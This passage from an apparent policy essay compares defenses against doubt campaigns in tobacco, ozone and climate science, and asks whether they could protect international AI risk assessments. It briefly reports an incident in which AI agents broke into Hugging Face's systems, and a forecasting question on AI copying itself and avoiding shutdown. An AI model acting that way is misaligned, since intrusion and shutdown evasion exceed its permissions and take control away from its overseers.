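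The case for delay may be strongest for code-breaking. *NSA seeks first look at AI code-breaking as oversight shifts* (Linford, December 2026) reported that Google and Anthropic had, at the NSA's request, paused AI research on breaking codes. The agency was considering security clearances for such work and a right to see the results first. If an AI system finds a way to break the encryption that banks use, the banks need time to replace it before criminals learn the method. But breaking codes is also part of the NSA's job, and after Dual EC, people will ask whether it wants the time to repair a weakness or to use it.

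### What American leaders have said

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". President Trump went further on September 14, 2026, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He offered no evidence, but such a claim from a head of state could harm an assessment more than anything a company says.

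The Trump administration had treated AI as dangerous in June, when it used export controls to take Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market for several weeks. A person can consistently fear AI-assisted cyberattacks and dismiss the risk of human extinction, but Trump's tone on the wider danger soon changed too. In October he created a task force on AI, and in early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the country far behind China. He also asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. In December the task force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Organized doubt campaigns usually keep the same message for longer than two months, so Trump's remarks look more like a politician changing his position. Such changes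 still make it hard for other governments to know what the United States believes.

The American position on international assessments has been steadier. *Time* reported that the United States backed the first International AI Safety Report but declined to back the 2026 edition. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

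That vote came five months before the panel published its first report, so the United States was objecting to the panel itself rather than to any finding. It has opposed most forms of global AI governance on the same grounds. The effect could still be similar to that of four oil producers refusing to "welcome" a climate report in 2018, because an American official can now dismiss the panel's conclusions without reading them.

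The panel's design limits how much any government can interfere from inside. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, reports that developing countries wanted a formal channel through which governments could guide the panel, and that rich countries strongly opposed one. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the AI panel's reports don't need governments' approval, so no government can delete a sentence. This also means that no government has committed to accepting the reports. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article and had negotiated for the developing countries, also points out that four of the panel's 40 experts work mainly for large American technology companies.

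### China and covert operations

Governments have secretly spread doubt about scientific matters before. In the 1980s the Soviet KGB spread the story that American military scientists had created AIDS. *Weaponized Health Communication* (Broniatowski et al., 2018) found that Russian accounts posing as ordinary Americans posted both for and against vaccines, which made opinion on a settled question look evenly divided. The study counted posts but did not measure whether they changed anyone's mind.

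The United States has done this too. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the American military had used fake social media accounts in 2020 and 2021 to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine, when few other vaccines were available there. The campaign was meant to damage China, but it put citizens of an American ally at risk.

No public document shows China, Russia or any other state running a covert campaign against the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel. China has taken part in both. Its government might want Americans to fear AI and slow down, or it might want its own companies' models to look safe. Outsiders know little about which it prefers. Khanna's complaint about propaganda concerns what Chinese models tell their users, not attacks on assessments.

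China's conduct over the origin of Covid suggests that a government can undermine an assessment simply by withholding data, without persuading anyone that a particular answer is wrong. When a joint team of Chinese and foreign experts studied the question for the World Health Organization in early 2021, China did not give the foreign members the raw data on many of the earliest patients. In 2025 another group of the organization's advisers reported that China had still not shared hundreds of early virus sequences or full information about the Wuhan laboratories, and that they could not settle the question without this material. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States or China, so either government could prevent an international panel from reaching a conclusion by refusing it access to its companies' models.

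## Which defenses against doubt campaigns have worked?

China stalled an international assessment on its own by withholding early Covid data. In the 1980s, by contrast, governments and chemical companies that had fought for years over regulation came to accept the same account of a danger to the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. They phased out the chemicals responsible.

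### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting into the stratosphere and releasing chlorine there. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide. The chlorine then loses the oxygen and can attack another ozone molecule, so a little chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone.

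DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes a response much like that of other industries. DuPont and other companies paid $3 million to $5 million for academic research, and DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs, but promised to stop making them "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". DuPont later defended the delay in a position statement, arguing that research could come first because ozone loss would be gradual.

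Consumers acted before the US government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other brands followed. The government later banned most such uses. American producers were left with too many factories and low prices, while European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

In the early 1980s, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. The revision was honest, but it made the danger seem smaller and removed much of the pressure for further rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

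In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. About 150 scientists from several countries were then finishing a joint assessment for the World Meteorological Organization, NASA and other bodies. Until then, separate national reports had given governments different numbers to argue about. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, applied models and assumptions like those in the joint assessment to the company's own market. CFC use was growing again by several percent a year, and in almost every scenario that growth would significantly reduce ozone. In September DuPont announced its support for an international limit.

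DuPont also had a commercial reason to want CFCs restricted. They had become a cheap commodity with thin profit margins, whereas DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face few competitors. If customers bought half as much at five times the price, revenue would rise to two and a half times its previous level. Customers could afford this because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But none of them would pay more while CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. It preferred an international treaty to stricter American rules that would not apply to its European competitors.

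In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century, before scientists had explained the Antarctic ozone hole. Soon afterward, results from research flights through the hole showed chlorine monoxide, as the chlorine theory predicted.

DuPont still resisted a complete phaseout. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the company stood by its 1975 promise but that he saw no evidence yet that called for dramatic cuts, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study. Later that month, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group led by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would stop making the most damaging CFCs, a business worth $600 million a year, the Los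 Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

### How much did the ozone assessments achieve?

DuPont credited the science for its decision, and one of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week it was made. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that nobody needed to, since the company had committed itself to substitutes in 1986 and knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules anyway. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, goes further and argues that the treaty and companies' choices of technology shaped each other.

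The timing helps to separate these explanations. DuPont's commercial prospects were much the same on March 24 as on March 4, so the panel's report probably explains why the company changed its position that month, but not why it could afford to. The climate assessments were at least as thorough, but oil companies had no more profitable substitute that only they could make. The ozone assessments therefore seem to have determined when DuPont changed its position and by how much, while substitutes and the threat of American regulation made it willing to change at all.

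Smith (1998) compares DuPont before 1986 with the oil companies of the 1990s, and says that from 1986 to 1988 DuPont lobbied for a stronger agreement than originally planned. That description of its lobbying fits the period after March 1988 better, since DuPont had until then wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. By 1991 it was urging the EPA to speed up.

The Ozone Trends Panel was also persuasive because it corrected errors in both directions, which made it hard for opponents to accuse it of accepting every alarming number. One set of satellite data had suggested a much larger loss of ozone. The panel found that part of the instrument had deteriorated in orbit, so it relied on corrected readings from the ground instead.

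Under the treaty, governments had to reconsider the limits at least every four years, using new assessments of the science and the available technology, so a weak first agreement did not have to be permanent. The companies also had less to gain by disputing a single report, since another would follow.

The United Nations Environment Programme recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs to work on its technology assessments, along with experts from governments and universities. If a chemical maker told diplomats that no substitute existed for cleaning circuit boards, these engineers could check the claim. Electronics companies found that they could wash many boards with water, or solder them so that they needed no cleaning. Because they did not wait for DuPont's replacement, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. In 1989 the technology panel reported that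 countries could cut CFC use by about 95 percent by 2000. The following year, in London, governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries.

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson gives these technical panels much of the credit for the later cuts. Their weakness was that some members worked for companies that sold particular solutions. DuPont, for instance, told Congress to be skeptical of claims that other technologies could replace its transitional chemicals, which still did some damage to ozone. Some of the later substitutes were also powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them.

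Countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the Montreal Protocol covers. In a January 2023 assessment, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

### Opening the files in court

Assessments counter doubt campaigns with better evidence about the risk, while lawsuits can uncover evidence about the campaigns themselves by forcing companies to hand over their files.

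Lawsuits against cigarette makers failed for about forty years. Smokers began suing in 1954, and the companies spent heavily to fight every case, told juries that smokers had chosen the risk, and paid no damages. Plaintiffs needed the companies' files to prove fraud, but few could afford to keep a case going long enough to get them.

In 1994, newspapers and researchers obtained internal papers that a law-firm employee had copied from Brown & Williamson's files, and Mississippi became the first state to sue for the cost of treating sick smokers. Because the plaintiff was a state, the companies couldn't argue that it had chosen to smoke. Other states then sued too. They had far more money than individual cancer patients and an incentive to share what they found.

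In Minnesota's case, the tobacco companies tried to keep thousands of documents secret as confidential legal advice. That protection does not cover advice used to further a crime or fraud, and in 1998 the judge ordered the release of about 39,000 of the documents. Minnesota settled that May. In November, the largest companies agreed to pay 46 other states about $206 billion over 25 years. The agreement also required the companies to close the Tobacco Institute and the industry's research council, and to put their documents online.

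The University of California, San Francisco, keeps more than 14 million tobacco documents in a searchable archive. No other defense has produced such direct evidence of a doubt campaign. Researchers used the files to trace the campaign against IARC's study of second-hand smoke, the payments for letters to medical journals, and the origins of TASSC. Negotiators of the international tobacco treaty could also cite them when arguing to keep the industry away from health policy.

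The US Justice Department sued the tobacco companies for racketeering in 1999 and asked for $280 billion of their past profits. An appeals court ruled in 2005 that the law allowed only remedies that would prevent future violations, so Judge Kessler could not take those profits when she ruled against the companies in August 2006. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking. The companies disputed the wording for years, and the corrections did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017. By then, appeals had removed a statement that the companies had deliberately deceived the public.

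Some of this delay was avoidable, but some is inherent in litigation. Courts compensate people for injuries that have already happened, and lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. By the time enough people had died to support the states' claims, the doubt campaign had already had most of its effect.

The settlement also left states that had sued over smoking dependent on it for income, because the companies' payments vary with cigarette sales. Most states have spent only a small fraction of the money on preventing smoking. And a company that has watched cigarette makers lose in court may put less in writing.

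### Keeping interested parties out

The tobacco files gave health officials a reason to stop treating the companies as just another group to consult. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty, which took effect in 2005, requires governments to protect their health policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines adopted in 2008 advise officials to meet the companies only when necessary, in public where possible, and to keep them off bodies that make tobacco policy.

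More than 180 countries have joined the treaty, but the United States has not. Compliance varies because each government applies Article 5.3 "in accordance with national law". In the Philippines, national law gives the tobacco industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco rules. Campaigners rank countries by how much the industry interferes, but countries that keep the companies out may differ from the others in other ways, which makes the rule's effect hard to judge from the rankings. The case for the rule rests mainly on known abuses it would have prevented, such as CORESTA's secret payments to a WHO adviser on pesticides.

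IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, has a more flexible rule for the panels that classify causes of cancer. An expert with a conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist" and answer questions, but can't lead the meeting, write about the cancer data or take part in the classification. The rule also covers experts with conflicts outside industry. Christopher Portier attended the 2015 glyphosate meeting as an invited specialist because he worked part-time for an environmental group, and he later became a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto. The rule denied him a vote, but it didn't prevent critics from attacking the panel over his presence.

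The usual objection to excluding people is that a panel loses those who know a product best. The ozone panels support this objection, since outsiders could not have judged the substitutes for CFCs as well. But most of the engineers on the technical panels worked for companies that bought CFCs, wanted a workable replacement and had little reason to defend the old product. When McFarland helped assess the damage itself, he was one industry scientist among many and could not block the result.

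This suggests asking what an expert's employer would lose if the panel reached an unwelcome conclusion. A cigarette company would lose its main business if governments acted on the evidence about smoking, whereas an electronics company could keep making circuit boards without CFCs. IARC's arrangement is a reasonable compromise when only a conflicted expert has the knowledge the panel needs. It doesn't help when a company refuses to share the data, because an invited specialist can decline to answer.

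### The IPCC's repairs

Rules can also protect an assessment from its own mistakes. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The figure came from a campaign group's report, and the IPCC kept it although reviewers had questioned it. When newspapers took up the error in January 2010, two months after the theft of the East Anglia emails, opponents used it to discredit the whole assessment.

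The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to investigate. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010 that the process had worked well overall but needed changes. The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy and no clear procedure for correcting published mistakes. Some authors had expressed high confidence in statements supported by little evidence, and the editors who checked responses to reviewers needed more authority.

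Over the next two years the IPCC adopted a correction procedure, stricter guidance on unpublished sources, an executive committee and a conflict-of-interest policy. The policy distinguishes conflicts of interest, such as a financial stake in a conclusion, from strong opinions, which the IPCC tries to balance by choosing authors with different views. The distinction let the IPCC keep authors who worked for oil companies or environmental groups if they had no disqualifying interest.

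No error has since caused the IPCC comparable trouble, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because such errors were already rare. The reforms make it harder for opponents to use one bad paragraph to discredit the rest of a report, but they could not stop governments from rejecting the IPCC's work for other reasons, as the United States did in 2026. They also create more work for authors, who are unpaid volunteers.

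### Warning people in advance

Corrections to false claims often come too late. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018) describes experiments in which people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned there had been none. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story.

Inoculation, or prebunking, means warning people, before a doubt campaign reaches them, that someone may try to mislead them. It also means showing them a weak example of the tactic and explaining what is wrong with it, in the hope that they will recognize the tactic when they meet it elsewhere.

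*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested this on two tactics. In one experiment, with 714 Americans, some participants read an article that gave climate scientists and contrarians equal space. In the other, with 392 people, the misleading text cited a petition against climate science with 31,000 signatures, more than 99 percent of them from people with no expertise in the subject. The inoculations explained how tobacco companies had used similar tactics, without mentioning the article or the petition. Participants then estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which is about 97 percent.

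| What participants read | False balance | Petition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9 | 54.5 |
| Misleading text | 63.5 | 44.5 |
| Inoculation, then misleading text | 70.0 | 51.6 |
| Statement of the consensus, then misleading text | 86.1 | Not tested |
| Inoculation only | Not tested | 50.4 |

The inoculation roughly canceled the harm from the false-balance article. The petition results are less certain, because the average drop could have been due to chance. The petition mainly misled people who strongly favored free markets, and the inoculation protected them. But the inoculation did not bring anyone's estimate of the scientific consensus close to 97 percent, and stating the consensus worked much better against false balance.

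A larger test of six different inoculations found that they gave almost no protection. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, showed 20 real misleading tweets about climate change to most of their 6,816 participants. The tweets reduced people's positive feelings toward climate action by 0.33 standard deviations and their belief in climate change by less. Any effect of the inoculations on feelings or beliefs was smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, which would put the average inoculated person ahead of at most 58 percent of those who were not inoculated.

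Five of the six inoculations seemed to help against the first tweet. By the twentieth, the benefit had almost disappeared, which is a serious problem because real campaigns repeat their messages. The texts were also weaker than those of Cook and colleagues, because most warned of misleading information and then praised scientists or climate action without explaining what was wrong with a misleading argument. The one that asked people to think about accuracy did make them better at telling true statements from false ones.

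Inoculations also wear off. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with a total of 11,759 people. A text about the climate consensus had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. For people who read it again after eight days, the effect at 29 days was 0.48, although the gain over a single reading could have been due to chance. A game in which players spread fake news had a similar effect at first, but the effect was no longer statistically detectable nine days later. How long the protection lasted depended mostly on how much people remembered.

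### Does inoculation work outside the laboratory?

The most encouraging field result comes from Instagram, where van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues ran a 19-second video about emotional manipulation as an advertisement to young British users (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026). In a one-question poll, 60 percent of those who had seen the video recognized a manipulative headline, compared with 38 percent of a control group. Five months later the figures were 66 and 44 percent.

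These numbers probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers could not assign users to groups completely at random, and only people who had watched at least half of the video counted as inoculated. They had to target 188,137 control users to get 403 answers, but only 45,285 inoculated users. Inoculated users were about four times as likely to answer, so they may have been more interested in the subject from the start.

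Learning to recognize manipulation in a quiz may also not change what people do. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed a similar video to people scrolling through a simulated feed. In four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced the sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed contained only artificial posts designed to test that one tactic. It did not change sharing when the feed included real tweets or a mixture of tactics.

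In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) report a field trial of advertisements that targeted 967,640 Twitter users. They found no meaningful change in what people posted, but probably only about 7.5 percent of the targeted users saw an advertisement. The trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it is weak evidence either way.

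Researchers who have combined many experiments disagree about whether inoculation makes people better at telling true claims from false ones or only more suspicious. For example, someone who sees ten true and ten false headlines might reject six of the false ones and two of the true ones. If, after a warning, she rejects eight false headlines and four true ones, she catches more falsehoods but is no better at telling the two apart. This matters a great deal for defenses against doubt campaigns, because someone who trusts nothing already doubts the scientific findings that such campaigns target.

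*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved judgment without making people more suspicious in general. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which covers 30 experiments and 30,530 people, reaches the opposite conclusion. *Re-examining the bad news game* found that the game did not help people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

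An earlier, widely cited meta-analysis can't settle the matter. In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) found that at least 11 of the studies behind one of that meta-analysis's main results, with more than a third of the total weight, should not have been included. Sander van der Linden, who helped develop many of the inoculations, is a co-author of the favorable meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, so a test designed jointly with the skeptics would be more convincing.

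Inoculation can work against misleading alarm as well as misleading reassurance. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) warned people about extreme portrayals of climate change. Among 521 participants, the warning made posts with such portrayals seem 0.68 standard deviations more manipulative and improved people's ability to identify them.

### Telling people what experts agree on

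A simpler defense is to tell people how many experts agree. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, showed 10,527 people either a neutral message or one saying that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Those who read the 97 percent figure raised their estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations more than the others. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and the figure had no direct effect on their support for public action.

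The message worked better on people who had not heard it before, people who trusted climate scientists less, and people on the political right, so a short statement of agreement can correct a false impression without driving opponents further away. But two thirds of the participants had university degrees, and researchers did not follow them for long. The method also requires real agreement among experts. A communicator who invents agreement, or presents agreement on a broad concern as agreement on a specific forecast, gives opponents a fair reason to object.

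### Which defenses have the best evidence?

These defenses are hard to rank because the best-tested ones had the smallest effects. Psychologists can test a message by randomly assigning thousands of people to read it, but nobody can randomly assign countries to an ozone treaty. The order below reflects the strength of the evidence that each defense changed what governments did or what the public knew about a real dispute. Ranking by experimental rigor alone would put consensus messages first.

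| Defense | Best evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered release of files | Millions of tobacco documents and a racketeering judgment | Arrives after the harm |
| Repeated joint assessments with technical panels | The ozone treaty and DuPont's reversal in 1988 | May depend on profitable substitutes |
| Consensus messages | Randomized test in 27 countries | Little effect beyond perceived agreement |
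| Conflict-of-interest rules | Past abuses that they would have barred | Few measurements of results |
| Inoculation | Many trials with conflicting results | Fades, and may not change behavior |
| Disclosure statements alone | Trials that found no benefit, or harm | Readers don't know how much to discount |

Disclosure statements are the weakest of these defenses. In a trial published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues gave some peer reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withheld them from others, across 1,480 manuscripts. Both groups gave the papers almost the same scores. Reviewers are trained to look for weaknesses, so ordinary readers would probably do no better.

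Disclosure can even make matters worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high exaggerated the value, especially when they had to reveal how they were paid. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for this. The advisers may have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because Barnes and Bero could not have measured the tobacco funding effect without knowing who had ties to the industry. But it helps investigators who can compare many papers far more than it helps a reader who has only one.

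Voluntary promises also failed. The cigarette makers broke their 1954 promise to put health first. DuPont eventually kept its 1975 promise, but for 13 years the company itself decided which research was credible.

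## Could the same defenses protect AI risk assessments?

Scientists who studied smoking could buy cigarettes in shops and count lung cancer cases in hospitals without the tobacco companies' help. Outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access. AI companies also employ many of the people best able to interpret such tests. Health officials lost little by excluding cigarette makers from their meetings, but an AI panel that excluded developers would lose much of its evidence and expertise.

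### How the assessment bodies work

The International AI Safety Report began when Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it after a summit in 2023, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser who gave technical feedback, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. Their secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

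The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets more formal rules for the UN panel. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. In his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, António Guterres said the UN's telecommunication, digital and cultural bodies had reviewed the candidates. He then recommended 40 names to the Assembly.

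| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' part in choosing people | Each nominates an adviser | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
| Who decides on the text | The chair and the writers | The members, by broad consensus |
| Can a government delete a sentence? | No | No |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute | UN digital office, with other UN bodies |

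Some governments distrusted the selection anyway. The American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine abstained from the vote and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN could answer both complaints better if it published its reasons for choosing each member.

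The IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment, whereas the UN panel first met in March 2026 and published a report in July. Between annual reports it can also issue short briefs, which get less scrutiny, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. The panel posted its September brief on the OpenAI incident, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, as an "advance unedited version", and promises on the brief's page to list earlier versions beside any new one. This is a sensible precaution, because Ben Santer's critics accused him of secretly rewriting a chapter, and a public record of changes lets anyone check such an accusation.

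Santer's critics also exploited a gap in the IPCC's rules, and the UN panel's rules have bigger gaps. Governments couldn't agree on detailed procedures, so they left the panel's chairs to write them. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the July report doesn't explain how members chose their topics or what they did when they disagreed. They want the panel to set out competing views and state how confident it is in each finding. That would also make the panel harder to attack, since opponents couldn't claim to have exposed a disagreement it had already described.

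The two assessments are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least three more members of the UN panel (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) are listed as contributors to the Bengio and colleagues report. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. An opponent who discredited Bengio would also damage both assessments.

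### Conflicts of interest

Candidates for the UN panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures current. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish these declarations, and it has no rule on when a member must stay out of a decision. By July the panel had published none. It named its donors, which were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts. (Tech Policy Press, which ran the complaint by Tucker and colleagues, also discloses a grant from Omidyar.)

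Other scientific bodies handle experts' declarations of interest differently. The European Medicines Agency publishes them in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps them confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN panel would have done well to publish them too. In September, Ahmed reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after he wrote about the panel's ties to donors. If the panel had disclosed those ties in the spring, readers would have learned of them from the panel instead of from an exposé.

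The European Union (2025) adopted a stricter regulation, under which experts on the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act should be independent of any AI provider. The four members of the UN panel who work mainly for large American technology companies would not meet that requirement. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. Google is a major investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

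A compromise would be to admit such experts but limit what they decide. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests a core of experts without direct industry or government ties, plus up to three people with industry ties in each working group. The ozone treaty's technical panels relied on engineers from companies that bought CFCs, so an AI panel could look for those people among AI's customers, such as banks and hospitals that run AI agents. Potential victims can also supply information. The UN panel's brief on the OpenAI incident drew partly on disclosures by Hugging Face, whose systems the agents involved had broken into, so OpenAI did not control all the evidence.

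A panel with well-chosen members can still lack the data it needs. Barral can explain how a laboratory tests its models, but she can't hand over Google's confidential results on her own authority. The General Assembly told the panel to analyze existing research and gave it no power to demand anything from a company.

### Getting evidence out of the companies

National laws can supply some of that power. Casper and colleagues recommend 15 evidence-gathering rules, nine of which would make developers document things such as their risk assessments, security measures and shutdown procedures. These rules address a weakness of lawsuits, which is that fear of them gives companies a reason not to record dangers at all. Lawyers commonly advise engineers to be careful about what they put in an email. If the law requires a written risk assessment, leaving the danger out is itself a violation.

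A company could still comply with empty paperwork. Casper and colleagues would therefore let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that a company with a careless assessment would look bad beside the others. In February 2025 none of the seven governments they examined had adopted this rule. They also address the objection that such records will lead to stricter regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work, so it is a good reply to anyone who has asked for more evidence first.

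California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They don't have to let outsiders check their risk assessments, but they must disclose how far outsiders took part. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The emergency office must publish anonymized summaries from 2027, so an assessment panel will have summary data before it has details of individual incidents.

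SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. This comes close to outlawing a doubt campaign, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that cites a real study and omits less favorable ones would probably have a defense.

The law's whistleblower protection is narrow too. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover public posts. It probably wouldn't have covered Jacob Coxon's warning even if he had still worked at Anthropic, because he posted it on X and it described a general danger.

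In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the law require every frontier AI company to host outside evaluators. They could see failed tests and internal arguments that never reach a published report. Anthropic currently lets METR's staff in voluntarily and can send them away. A law would help only if it also let evaluators publish unwelcome conclusions and stopped companies from dismissing them for doing so.

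Investigators can also demand documents that already exist. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for records of safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission generally has to keep such records confidential, so the public may see them only if the commission brings a case. Nine states are suing OpenAI, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Their complaints allege harm to ChatGPT users, so the files the states obtain may contain little about whether people can keep control of AI agents.

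| Route to evidence | What it obliges | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, no retaliation against some staff | In force |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments and incident reports for the most capable models; regulators can demand documents and test models | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| Amodei's proposal | Evaluators inside every frontier company | No law; voluntary at Anthropic |
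| Federal subpoenas | Handing records to the Federal Trade Commission | Investigation under way |
| State lawsuits | Handing relevant files to the plaintiffs | Pending |

Minnesota's tobacco case took about four years, which was fast. California and the EU have at least required some reporting before a disaster, which no government did for cigarettes. But none of these measures gives an international panel direct access to a model.

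### Agreeing on what would change minds

More evidence doesn't help if people can't agree on what it means. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and say in advance how each result would change their views. In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute recommended continuing to demand further research. That is harder to do when the opponents have already said which research would be enough.

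The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried this in 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical of the risk. The worried half were all experts on AI or its risks, and the skeptical half were mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events. They read each other's arguments, debated them for weeks, and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

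Neither group had moved much by the end, when the worried group's median estimate was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected a question this good to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

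One reason is that the same answer can push both sides in the same direction. Suppose a worried forecaster estimates the risk at 20 percent, thinks a question is equally likely to be answered yes or no, and would raise her estimate to 25 percent after a yes. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15 percent after a no, because her present estimate should be the average of the two. If a skeptic would go from 0.12 to 1 percent after a yes, that answer would widen the gap between them from about 20 points to 24, even though both have learned something from it.

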